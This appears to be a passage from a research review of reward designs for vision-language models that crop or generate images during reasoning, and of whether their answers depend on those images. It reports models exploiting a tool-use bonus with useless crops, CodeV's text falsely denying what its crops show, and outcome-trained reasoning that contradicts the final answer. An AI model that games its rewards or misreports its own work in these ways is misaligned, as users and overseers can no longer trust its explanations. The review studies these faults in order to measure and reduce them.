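A crop can be sufficient and still have no effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues expected their reward to make the answer depend more on the crops, and repeated their noise experiment to check. Replacing the crops with noise lowered the full-reward model's accuracy on V\* by 3.14 points (p = 0.07). The same edit had lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.52 points and raised Pixel Reasoner's by 0.55.

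They take the lower p-value as a sign that the crops had a greater impact. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, as the American Statistical Association warns in the 2016 statement they cite. A tiny effect can have a very small p-value if the test includes enough questions. The size of the effect here is the drop of 3.14 points, or six questions out of 191. The p-value corresponds to seven answers that changed from right to wrong and one that changed from wrong to right. DeepEyes lost one question overall, and the difference between losing six and losing one could easily be due to chance.

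The HR-Bench results provide no further support. Noise raised the full-reward model's accuracy by 1.0 points on the 4K version and lowered it by 1.4 points on the 8K version, but neither change was significant.

Meanwhile, the model became more sensitive to changes in its text. Inserting a mistake lowered its accuracy on V\* by 17.8 points, compared with 13.1 for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel Reasoner. By the standard Liu and colleagues applied to the older models, the new model relies on its text even more than those models do.

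That isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that writes down what a good crop shows and answers from that description would respond the same way. The noise edit still can't distinguish such a model from one that ignores its crops. Returning random crops while the model is still reasoning, as Wang, Peng and colleagues did in their audit, would be a much better test of the new reward.

Causal use also lacks a matched comparison. Liu and colleagues report noise results for their final model but not for the runs with the other three rewards. DeepEyes learned from the same questions as that model but without a cold start, and Pixel Reasoner had a larger cold start and different training questions. Even a clear difference in the noise test could not have been attributed to the reward alone.

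### What a tool-use bonus changes

Liu and colleagues blame the collapse in sufficiency on the curiosity bonus, which they think the model exploited by making useless crops. But in Su and colleagues' settings, the bonus disappears once more than 30 per cent of the rollouts for a question use the tool. Crops appeared in 95 per cent of the cold-start examples, and the trained model averaged 0.99 calls per question on V\*. If Liu and colleagues kept that threshold, the model would have received the bonus on few questions, which makes their explanation less certain.

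The penalty for extra calls would still have applied. It takes 0.05 off the reward for every call after the first, which could discourage a model from looking again when its first crop misses. The run with answer and format rewards had no penalty and made 1.43 calls per question. But making only one call can't fully explain the worse crops, because the model trained for sufficiency also made one call and usually aimed it well. The curiosity reward as a whole led to worse crops in this run, but the experiment doesn't show which part was responsible.

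Training with this reward doesn't always lead to the collapse either. The released Pixel Reasoner was trained with the same kind of reward, and its crops were sufficient in 41.0 per cent of its V\* rollouts, compared with 7.9 per cent in the new run. Its training questions and cold start were different. With the sufficiency reward, though, changing the questions made little difference. When Liu and colleagues trained on Pixel Reasoner's questions instead of DeepEyes's, sufficiency on V\* was 75.1 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent originally.

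The run with answer and format rewards had no bonus, but its final model still called the tool on 89 per cent of V\* questions. Tool use had collapsed in the versions of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner trained without a bonus. The cold start may have helped prevent a collapse here, or the run may have been too short for one, since tool use took about 240 steps to reach zero in Su and colleagues' experiment.

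*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* contains a simpler test of a bonus for tool use. Ma and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in their main experiment. They then repeated it with the same amount of training and the same tests, but added 0.1 to the reward for rollouts that both called the tool and answered correctly. DeepEyes gives its bonus under the same condition.

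The bonus mainly made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, both on questions it could answer without the tool and on questions it couldn't. As a result, the model corrected more of its mistakes but also turned more of its correct answers into wrong ones. When it called the tool on questions it would otherwise fail, its success rate improved only modestly.

Suppose that, without the tool, the model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. At first it calls the tool on 20 of the 60, which corrects 3 answers, and on 10 of the 40, which spoils 1. If a bonus makes it call the tool on 40 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, and the rates of correcting and spoiling answers stay the same, it corrects 6 answers and spoils 3. The net gain rises from 2 to 3, although the model has become no better at using its crops.

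The bonus had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which could crop before the experiment. In all its runs, including one without any tool during training, tool calls gradually both corrected and spoiled fewer answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect of a simple bonus depends on how familiar the starting model is with the tool, and that this doesn't change their main finding.

This counts against the idea that a tool-use bonus necessarily makes the model produce many useless crops during training. If it did, removing the bonus should have led to fewer calls with a clearly higher success rate, and that didn't happen. However, Ma and colleagues measured changes in accuracy and didn't check what the crops showed. A call can precede a corrected answer even if the crop didn't influence that answer.

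In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded each zoom regardless of where it landed. The model zoomed more, but its crops were no more accurate and its answers often got worse. With no reward for zooming, the model zoomed a lot early in training and then almost stopped. Wang and colleagues' bonus didn't depend on the answer, which may be why it did more damage than the one Ma and colleagues used.

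### Rewarding crops that match an annotated box

The same paper tests a more informative reward, which scores each crop by its overlap with an annotated region. The training set has about 8,000 questions, and each comes with a box around the evidence. The overlap $u_k$ is the area shared by crop $k$ and its box, divided by the total area that the two cover together. The score is

$$r_k = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{base}} + \eta \, n_k & \text{if the overlap is above the threshold } h_0, \\ -R_{\mathrm{base}} & \text{if it is below,} \end{cases}$$

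where $n_k$ counts the whole steps of a fixed size by which the overlap exceeds the threshold. A crop that passes therefore earns more the better it fits the box. The rollout's reward includes the average of these scores, minus a penalty for too many crops, along with the usual terms for the answer and format. A rollout with no crops scores 0 on this part.

The choice of threshold is delicate. If a share $p$ of the model's crops is above it, the expected base score of a crop is

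$$p R_{\mathrm{base}} - (1-p) R_{\mathrm{base}} = (2p - 1) R_{\mathrm{base}}.$$

Unless more than half of the crops pass, the model scores higher on this part of the reward by not cropping. A usable crop can also easily fail a strict threshold. If the crop contains the entire bucket but is twice as wide and twice as high as the box, the overlap is only 0.25.

Wang and colleagues found this problem in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stopped zooming. With a threshold of 0.2, it kept zooming, but less accurately than with their final method, which starts leniently and becomes stricter as the model improves. The table gives the main results on V\*. "Box covered" is the average percentage of the annotated box that the crops include.

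| Version | Answer accuracy | Box covered | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.4 | 28.2 | 2.65 |
| No reward for overlap | 87.6 | – | – |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 87.9 | – | – |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 1.12 |
| Same credit for all parts of a rollout | 88.9 | 78.2 | 1.17 |
| Unfiltered training questions | 79.9 | 47.3 | 1.39 |
| Full method (ViRL) | 90.4 | 87.3 | 1.04 |

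Dashes mark the versions that no longer cropped. The overlap reward clearly taught the model to keep cropping and to aim its crops well. It helped accuracy much less. The full method scored 2.8 points higher than the version without that reward, a difference of about five V\* questions.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, ViRL adjusts the credit within a rollout. It multiplies the advantage of each crop's tokens by a factor that depends on the crop's overlap. In a successful rollout, a well-placed crop gets extra credit and a misplaced one gets less. In an unsuccessful rollout, a misplaced crop gets extra blame. Removing this adjustment lowered coverage of the box from 87.3 to 78.2 per cent, so how a reward is divided among the steps can matter as well as its total.

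The result with unfiltered questions shows that changing the reward isn't enough. This version kept the reward for overlap but covered only 47.3 per cent of the box. Without the filter, some questions didn't need a close look, and some annotated boxes may not have contained the right evidence. Bad boxes would make the reward misleading, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to easy questions.

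Wang and colleagues describe the trained model's crops as faithful evidence for its answers, but their measurements support the narrower claim that the crops usually contain the evidence. They didn't replace the crops to see whether the answers changed, or check the model's sentences about the crops.

They also cite results on VLind, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows the image when the image conflicts with what language alone would suggest. ViRL scored 76.1 per cent, compared with 67.4 for its starting model and 70.0 for DeepEyes. This is reasonable evidence that ViRL relies more on images. But ViRL could be using the original picture, so we can infer little about its crops from this result.

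### How the right crop can earn a reward with the wrong description

CodeV's training replaces annotated boxes with a judge model. In the reward of Hou and colleagues,

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\mathrm{acc}} \, r^{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) + \lambda_{\mathrm{tool}} \, r^{\mathrm{tool}}(\tau),$$

$r^{\mathrm{acc}}$ scores the answer, and $r^{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool's outputs. The two weights are between 0 and 1. The judge accepts a crop that shows any object relevant to the question, even if the question is about two objects. Liu and colleagues' sufficiency reward is stricter, since a judge must be able to answer the whole question from the crops.

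Hou and colleagues report that CodeV's correct answers come with a relevant crop much more often than those of DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner, with no loss of accuracy. Their test closely resembles CodeV's training reward, because it also uses a judge model to check whether any crop shows a target object. Zhao and colleagues provide more independent support by comparing crops with annotated boxes, although CodeV's first crops scored only slightly higher than DeepEyes's.

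Yet when the target was visible, CodeV usually reported that it wasn't. A hypothetical group of four rollouts for the beach question shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights are 1, the judge gives 1 for a crop of the bucket and 0 for a crop of the windbreak, and every rollout ends with the correct answer. CodeV's training subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get its advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

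| What the rollout does | $r^{\mathrm{tool}}$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the bucket and describes it correctly | 1 | 2 | +0.375 |
| Crops the bucket, denies seeing it, then crops it again | 1 | 2 | +0.375 |
| Crops the windbreak, admits the miss, then crops the bucket | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.125 |
| Crops the windbreak and claims to see the bucket | 0 | 1 | −0.625 |

The false denial gets the same advantage as the correct description. The tool score is an average, so a second crop of the bucket doesn't lower it. Worse, the false denial scores higher than an honest recovery from a bad crop. The reward discourages the false claim in the last row, but only because the crop is wrong. If the same rollout had correctly said that the crop showed a windbreak and then answered from the full photograph, it would have received the same reward.

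This arithmetic explains how false denials can survive training, but not why CodeV makes so many. This tendency may come from its cold start. Hou and colleagues' training includes a penalty for moving too far from the cold-start model. They value this penalty because it preserves sensible ways of using tools, but it could also preserve bad ways of describing the results.

The cold start was hard to leave out. Hou and colleagues found that, without one, rollouts that used code were right less often than direct answers, and the model soon stopped using code. Once a model stops making crops, a process reward can't improve them.

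### Matching a crop to a label written in advance

In *Walk the Talk*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward agreement between the model's text and its crops. The text is a short label that the model writes with the tool call, before it has seen the crop, so this is not a reward for truthful description. CLIP, a small model trained to match images with captions, then scores how well the label fits the returned image.

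With $y_i$ for the label and $v_i$ for the crop of call $i$, the score for a rollout with $K$ calls is

$$R_{\mathrm{sem}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda^{K-i} \, \mathrm{CLIP}(y_i, v_i).$$

The discount factor $\lambda$ gives earlier crops less weight, so a bad first crop lowers the score less than a bad last one. It also discourages long series of crops. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and two crops each score 0.3 against their labels, the rollout scores 0.285, compared with 0.3 for one such crop.

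Yang and colleagues convert the outcome reward and this score into separate advantages and add them:

$$A = A_{\mathrm{out}} + \beta A_{\mathrm{sem}}.$$

Normalising the CLIP score separately gives small differences a large effect. If half of the rollouts in a group score 0.24 and the other half 0.26, their semantic advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0.1 and 0.9. This provides a training signal even when every answer is correct, but CLIP must be reliable enough for such small differences to be meaningful.

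In the beach example, a call labelled "red bucket" that returns the windbreak would get a low score, so the reward should encourage better aim. The score doesn't cover what the model writes next, so it would be the same whether the model then reported the miss or described a bucket. The model could also raise its score by using a vaguer label such as "people on a beach", which would fit almost any part of the photograph.

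Yang and colleagues show that their method improved the match between labels and crops more than GRPO did. This is encouraging but not surprising, since their method directly rewards that match. They also report higher accuracy on several benchmarks and more stable training in long runs. They argue mathematically that the denser reward makes training updates less noisy, which could explain the stability even if the model's descriptions of its crops were no more truthful.

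### Which effects have been tested

None of these process rewards measures whether the model describes a returned crop truthfully. Feng and colleagues' *TACO* compares answers before and after a tool call, which brings it closer to measuring causal use, but it has no term for the accuracy of the description. Zhao and colleagues measured truthful description in a small test that added a reward for correct tool-free answers. FaithTwI's target recognition on V\* rose from 92.6 to 94.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

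The table lists the main comparisons. The last column shows whether the runs used the same training data and the same starting model, including any cold start. Figures are for V\* unless the row concerns another measure.

| Reward | What the test measured | Result | Matched data and starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity bonus (Liu and colleagues) | Sufficiency | 7.9 per cent, compared with 28.8 for answer and format rewards | Yes |
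| Sufficiency and minimality (Liu and colleagues) | Sufficiency | 75.9 per cent, compared with 28.8 for answer and format rewards | Yes |
| Sufficiency without minimality (Liu and colleagues) | Sufficiency | 58.1 per cent, with the whole picture returned twice | Yes |
| Sufficiency and minimality (Liu and colleagues) | Causal use | Noise crops cost 3.1 points, compared with 0.5 for DeepEyes | No |
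| Bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a call (Ma and colleagues) | Accuracy gained and lost through calls; no direct test of faithfulness | More of both for Qwen2.5-VL, little change for Qwen3-VL | Yes |
| Overlap with an annotated box (Wang and colleagues) | Location of crops | 87.3 per cent of the box covered; no crops without this reward | Yes |
| Relevance of tool outputs (Hou and colleagues) | Location of crops; truthful description in a later test by Zhao and colleagues | Crops usually show the target, but the text usually denies it | No |
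| Match between crop and advance label (Yang and colleagues) | Agreement with the model's expectation | Better agreement than with GRPO | Probably |
| Extra reward for tool-free answers (Zhao and colleagues) | Truthful description | 94.5 per cent correct, compared with 92.6 without it | Yes |

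## Evidence from text-only reasoning and from generated images

If outcome rewards cause unfaithful reasoning in general, they should also damage the reasoning of text-only models, which have no crop tool. And if models that were never trained with such rewards also fail to use generated images in their reasoning, the rewards can't be necessary for the effect.

### Text that contradicts the answer

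Many vision-language models receive a picture once and then reason about it in text. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this with four different rewards, using GRPO with the same training questions and eight rollouts per question in each run. They studied mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer. In their example, the model derives X = −11 in its reasoning but answers 10. An outcome reward gives this response full reward if 10 is correct.

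To measure this, a judge model extracts the conclusion that the text supports and compares it with the final answer, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing unit. The inconsistency rate is the share of responses in which the two disagree. The correct-but-inconsistent rate, CBIR, is the share of responses that have a correct answer and contradictory text. Subtracting it from accuracy gives reliability-conditioned accuracy:

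$$\mathrm{RC\text{-}Acc} = \mathrm{Acc} - \mathrm{CBIR}.$$

With an outcome reward alone, accuracy rose from 51 to 54 per cent during training. The inconsistency rate rose from 6 per cent at step 60 to 19 per cent at step 140. Most of the inconsistent responses had wrong answers, but the rate of correct but inconsistent responses also rose, from 2 to 6 per cent.

Reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct and have matching text, peaked at 51.2 per cent between steps 20 and 30 and then fell to 47.4. Overall accuracy can't be lower than this measure, so it was at least 51.2 per cent at the peak. Later training therefore added at most 2.4 points of overall accuracy, while reliability-conditioned accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

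The table gives final results in per cent, averaged over 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three benchmarks test mathematical reasoning and two test reasoning more broadly.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | RC-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Outcome only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Outcome and step scores | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Outcome and individual judge scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
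| Outcome and ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but correct answers with contradictory text offset practically all of that gain. Only the reward differed between the runs, so this comparison is better evidence about rewards than most comparisons of finished crop-and-zoom models. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model also produced contradictory text more often under the outcome reward, starting from a higher rate.

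Contradictions between the text and the answer were rare at the start of training. As with useless crops, equal reward doesn't explain why the rarer behaviour would become more common. Contradictory answers were also less accurate at the end of training. Based on the rates above, they were right about a third of the time, compared with nearly 60 per cent for the others.

One possible explanation is that models get more reward on hard questions when their answers contradict their reasoning. If a model's written derivation usually goes wrong on some geometry problem, but the answer it would give directly from the diagram is right 40 per cent of the time, then rollouts that derive one value but give the direct answer will earn more reward on average than rollouts that give the derived value. Across all questions, contradictory answers would still be wrong more often than consistent ones because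 they would occur mostly on hard questions. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this account but don't test it.

### Ranking the correct answers

The most successful reward in the experiment compares correct rollouts with one another. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct rollouts for a question together and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If $n$ rollouts are correct, and rollout $i$ beats $b_i$ of the others and ties with $c_i$, its raw score is

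$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2} c_i}{n - 1}.$$

Jia and colleagues subtract the average raw score of the correct rollouts from each correct rollout's raw score. They add the result, a ranking reward between −0.5 and 0.5, to the outcome reward of 1, while wrong answers still get 0.

Suppose four of eight rollouts for the bucket question correctly answer "red". The judge ranks one first, ties two for second, and ranks last the one whose text concludes that the bucket is blue. Their raw scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The advantages are about +1.79 for the best, +0.89 for the tied pair, 0 for the contradictory one and −0.89 for each wrong answer. Training no longer reinforces the contradictory rollout, although its answer was right. If all eight answers had been correct, that rollout would have received a negative advantage, whereas the model would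 have learned nothing from an outcome reward alone.

Having the same judge score each rollout separately from 0 to 1 worked nearly as well. Ranking led by only 2.4 points in reliability-conditioned accuracy, and repeating the two runs might change that. Jia and colleagues argue that ranking gives a steadier signal. When they repeated the scoring four times on fixed rollouts, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. The formula for converting ranks to rewards matters little, since the four they tried gave results between 53.2 and 54.7 per cent.

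The process reward model did much worse. It marks each reasoning step as true or false, and the reward is the average mark. Training with this reward kept contradictions fairly rare, but accuracy ended almost exactly where it started. Jia and colleagues suggest that the trained model's text drifts away from the kind of text the process reward model learned to judge.

The inputs to the two scoring models suggest another reason. By Jia and colleagues' definitions, the process reward model receives the picture, the question and the reasoning steps, but not the final answer, so it can't directly detect a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The judge receives the answer but not the picture, so it can detect a mismatch but can't check whether the text describes the picture correctly. The ranking reward's success therefore shows that a better reward can make text and answers agree, but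 not that the text became more accurate about the picture.

### Rewards that also check the picture

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues address both problems. They distinguish logical consistency, where the final answer follows from the reasoning, from visual grounding, where each step accurately describes the objects, attributes and spatial relations in the picture. Visual grounding is close to truthful description, except that the text refers to the original picture instead of a crop. On seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, they found poor consistency and grounding in two existing models, ViGoRL-Spatial and TreeVGR, and in models they trained with ordinary GRPO.

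Their method treats consistency and grounding as constraints that training must satisfy, and it adjusts the weight of each constraint by dual ascent. In its standard form, this technique updates a weight $\lambda$ after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\kappa - \bar{c})\bigr),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average score, $\kappa$ is the target and $\eta$ is a step size. If the target for consistency is 0.95 and the batch averages 0.75, the weight goes up. Once the average passes 0.95, it comes down again. A fixed bonus can be too small to matter or so large that the model neglects the answer, while this weight keeps growing only as long as the constraint is unmet.

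The inconsistency rate fell from 24.5 to 1.7 per cent, and the grounding score improved by 13 per cent. Accuracy was also higher than with ordinary GRPO. Training can be expected to improve what it directly targets, but the grounding result adds evidence missing from the crop-and-zoom experiments, in which no process reward scored whether the text after a crop was true. It suggests that researchers could also reward truthful descriptions of crops.

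*Faithful-MR1* (2026) similarly distinguishes misreading a picture from reading it correctly but then dropping or contradicting what was read. It rewards the use of visual evidence by masking the relevant regions of the picture and finding the words in a response whose probabilities change most. A correct response gets extra reward if the model's attention to the picture is more than twice as high at those words as at the others. With the same 19,200 training examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3 per cent on seven benchmarks with the full method and 47.9 with ordinary GRPO. But the full method also includes an earlier training stage that directs the model's attention to annotated regions, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone. High attention also doesn't prove that the model used the picture, as Pixel Reasoner's claims about black images showed.

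### False captions and false starts

A 2026 workshop study tested how easily misleading text can override the picture. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes tests of five models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. One test adds a false caption to the question. Another supplies the first two sentences of the model's reasoning, which restate the question and then make a false claim about the picture. If the question is how many chairs there are, the caption and the supplied reasoning might both wrongly give the number as five. The main benchmarks concern spatial relations, and the researchers added V\* and two others to check whether the results carry over to more general questions.

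They report that reinforcement learning can make models less robust to such text and their reasoning less faithful, even as benchmark scores rise. "Faithful" again means that the reasoning agrees with the answer. In one example, the model generates a long argument that a room has one curtain, then chooses the correct option, two.

Their judge, Qwen3-32B, reads only text. It must count a response as inconsistent if the final answer is missing or cut off, so a model that often reaches its length limit would look less faithful than it is. It must also count a response with no reasoning as consistent, so a model that skips its reasoning would look perfectly faithful. Jia and colleagues' judge abstains when there is no valid answer, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

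The researchers also trained their own models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Jia and colleagues used a small penalty, but contradictions still grew in their outcome-only run, so a penalty of that size evidently isn't enough to prevent them.

### Why a contradiction is different from an unused crop

The windbreak rollout from the beach example would pass all of these consistency tests because its text and answer agree, even though neither is connected to the crop. A rollout that correctly describes a crop of the red bucket and then answers "blue" has the opposite fault.

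An answer that contradicts the reasoning text is a different failure from an answer that doesn't depend on the cropped image. DeepEyes is very consistent in its text, since its final answer nearly always matches any answer it gave before calling the tool. Training it to be more consistent would do little to make it use its crops, and might even make it less likely to revise its early answers.

The failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. A user can spot a contradiction by reading the response, but has to open the crop to spot a false description. Only an intervention can reveal that the model did not use the crop. Contradictions are also much easier to penalise during training, because a text-only judge can detect them.

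The studies of text-only reasoning therefore support the reward explanation by analogy. They show that an outcome reward can make the reasoning worse while accuracy rises, and that rewarding the reasoning itself can prevent this. We can't determine from them how much of DeepEyes's behaviour has the same cause.

### Generated images that mislead

Unlike a crop, a generated image can add things that aren't in the original picture, so relying on it can make the answer worse. In *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to write a short hint describing a helper image that would make the question easier. An image generator produced the helper from the hint and the original picture, and the model then answered with everything in its context. In one case, the helper showed a large white stool instead of the small blue one that the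 question was about.

Across 13 pairings of a model with a generator, helper images lowered average accuracy on ten tasks by 3.7 points compared with direct answers. Accuracy fell in 106 of 130 cases. Accuracy fell most on V\*, by 21 points on average, because generators tend to lose or change small details.

These averages mix the effect of the image with the effect of stopping to write a hint. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a control with Qwen3-VL-8B and the generator FLUX.1-Kontext that kept the hint the same and changed only the added image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RoboSpatial-Compatibility asks whether an object would fit in a given place, and ChartQAPro is a benchmark of questions about charts.

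| Added after the hint | V\* | RoboSpatial-Compatibility | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.21 | 59.05 | 39.86 |
| A second copy of the original | 58.64 | 52.38 | 39.79 |
| The generated helper | 49.74 | 60.95 | 39.79 |

On V\*, the helper image lowered accuracy by 10.47 points compared with the hint alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.71 to 16.75). It turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy was also 8.9 points lower with the helper than with a copy of the original image, so the presence of a second image doesn't explain the drop. The content of the generated image evidently affected the answers, so the model used its intermediate images by the standard of causal use, even though they made it less accurate.

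The other two benchmarks showed no clear effect. On ChartQAPro the average hardly changed, but 55 of the 1,425 answers switched between right and wrong, almost equally in each direction. On RoboSpatial-Compatibility, 12 of the 13 pairings had gained accuracy compared with direct answers, which makes sense for a task about imagining an object in a new place. But the control showed no significant benefit from the image itself, so some of those gains may come from writing the hint.

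The hint may also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 81.6 per cent of the V\* questions correctly when it answered directly, about 21 points more than with a hint and no image. The two tests differ in some settings, so the comparison is rough, but the hint may have lowered the model's accuracy more than the image did. Ma and colleagues found a similar handicap when they only described a crop tool in the prompt.

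Yu and colleagues also tested crops on the 43 V\* questions for which the hint specified a crop or zoom. The model answered 31 correctly with a real crop, 30 with the hint alone and 22 with a generated version of the crop. Compared with the hint alone, real crops added only one correct answer and generated ones lost eight, so the gap between the two came almost entirely from the generated images lowering accuracy.

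### Accurate images and correct answers

*Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with stronger image generators and tasks that suit them. Its system, ReImaGin, lets an existing model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 request images while it reasons, without further training. These images might remove an obstruction or make dashed lines solid so that they are easier to trace. The system did better than answering without tools on all six tasks and with all three models tested, using instructions the researchers wrote for each task.

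The researchers checked 120 of the generated images by hand and called an image faithful if it correctly carried out the request. They found that 75 per cent were faithful. The final answer was correct in 87 per cent of cases with a faithful image and 43 per cent of cases with an unfaithful one.

A model that ignored every image could produce exactly the same figures, so they do not show that the answers depend on the images. For example, 80 of the 120 questions might be easy and 40 hard, and the model might answer 98 per cent of the easy ones and 32 per cent of the hard ones correctly whatever the generator returns. The generator might also do better on easy questions, producing faithful images for 75 of the 80 easy ones but only 15 of the 40 hard ones.

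| | Faithful image | Unfaithful image |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75 | 5 |
| Hard questions | 15 | 25 |
| Expected correct answers | 78.3 of 90 (87%) | 12.9 of 30 (43%) |

The images make no difference in this example. The correlation exists only because the same questions are hard for both the generator and the model. The real audit pooled tasks of very different difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.6 per cent on depth perception and 42.3 per cent on puzzles, so differences in difficulty quite likely account for part of the gap. Singhi and colleagues describe the relationship as correlational.

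Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the image generator with a tool that returned its input unchanged, while keeping the prompts and all other tools the same. The model could still call the tool, so any drop in performance had to come from the content of the returned image. Results got worse on all six tasks. Accuracy on path tracing fell from 89.0 to 77.5 per cent, which is hard to attribute to chance. The drop on puzzles, from 42.3 to 36.5 per cent, is much weaker evidence because that test has only 26 questions.

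On spatial questions that require combining two views of a room, Gemini's accuracy was 51.0 per cent with a single generated image and 59.0 per cent when a selector model chose the most accurate of ten. With the tool that returned its input unchanged, accuracy was 54.5 per cent. A single unselected image may therefore have been slightly worse than no new image, much as Yu and colleagues found on V\*, although these figures come from only 100 questions.

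Neither study trained the models it tested, so neither can link the models' behaviour to a particular reward. But both found that some intermediate images affected the answers, for better or worse, which counts against any general claim that vision-language models ignore images added during their reasoning.

### Unused images without an outcome reward

ThinkMorph-7B is a more useful case because the available account of its training describes imitation but no outcome reward. *SelfThinker* (Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that ThinkMorph-7B's developers fine-tuned BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate images, on example rollouts with helper images designed by people, such as red boxes around a search target or a path drawn on a map.

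Chen and Huang then trained a new model, SelfThinker, from ThinkMorph. They sampled six rollouts per problem, each with one generated helper image, and scored each image $v$ by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer $d$:

$$u(v) = \log p(d \mid I, q, v) - \log p(d \mid I, q).$$

The researchers kept the best image if it scored higher than nearly all of a set of images generated for other problems. A teacher copy of the model then received the problem with this image, while a student copy received only the problem. Training pushed the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers used the correct answers to help select the images, but they did not reward the student for answering correctly.

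Chen and Huang tested both models on 1,092 visual search problems, with and without the selected helper image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the model received | ThinkMorph-7B | SelfThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and helper image | 45.9 | 99.0 |
| Problem only | 39.7 | 98.9 |
| Helper image only | 35.4 | 96.5 |

Removing the helper images made almost no difference to SelfThinker, so a model can end up not needing them even without an outcome reward. However, SelfThinker was deliberately trained to answer from the original picture as if it had the helper image. It could still read the helper images very well when it had nothing else, so they were redundant even though the model could use them. This is a clear example of training that makes images unnecessary, but it does little to explain why DeepEyes ignores crops when it is unsure of the answer.

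The 98.9 per cent score also needs some caution. Chen and Huang held out only 500 visual search problems, so most of the test problems must have come from the training set. But a version of SelfThinker trained only on navigation puzzles scored 92.9 per cent on the same problems, and it also did equally well with or without the helper. Memorised answers therefore can't be the main reason the helper was redundant.

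ThinkMorph's loss of about six points seems to show that it used its helper images, but some of the loss may come from questions that it never finished answering. When Chen and Huang turned off image generation in other tests, ThinkMorph often stopped where it would have begun an image. It completed an answer on only 32 to 73 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Other results for ThinkMorph suggest that its own images contribute little on visual search. An image generated for the problem had a higher $u(v)$ than one generated for a different problem 54.1 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The usefulness of a rollout's image had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct (0.022). The correlation may be low partly because $u(v)$ depends on the length of the answer and the format of the prompt, which makes it hard to compare between problems. Still, ThinkMorph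 learned from examples, by Chen and Huang's account, so outcome rewards don't seem to be necessary for a model to generate largely irrelevant images.

Helper images also contributed less to SelfThinker's training than its headline result suggests. SelfThinker averaged 64.0 per cent on seven benchmarks, up from 52.7 for ThinkMorph, but the student still reached 61.8 when the teacher received random noise instead of a helper image. The 64.0 was also the best of 13 training runs, which averaged 62.4, only 0.6 points above the reported result with noise. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the content of the images, probably in part from the habit of finishing an answer without first generating a picture.

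### The missing comparison of rewards

None of these three studies trains an image-generating model with different outcome or process rewards and then tests whether its answers depend on its images. *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in its training method, which uses GRPO on a model that generates its own images and rewards format, the final result and the logic of each written step. It also reduces the reward of a successful rollout that takes more steps than another successful one, which is nearly the reverse of a tool-use bonus.

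But the task in their study is to create or edit a picture, so the intermediate images are drafts of the final picture. A misplaced object in a draft can directly lower the outcome reward if it is still misplaced in the final picture. When the final output is a short answer to a question, a misleading intermediate image doesn't lower the outcome reward as long as the answer is right.

A direct test could train two copies of a model like BAGEL from the same cold start, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for generated images that improve its answers. Swapping the generated images while each trained model is still reasoning would show whether the added reward changed how much the answers depend on the images.
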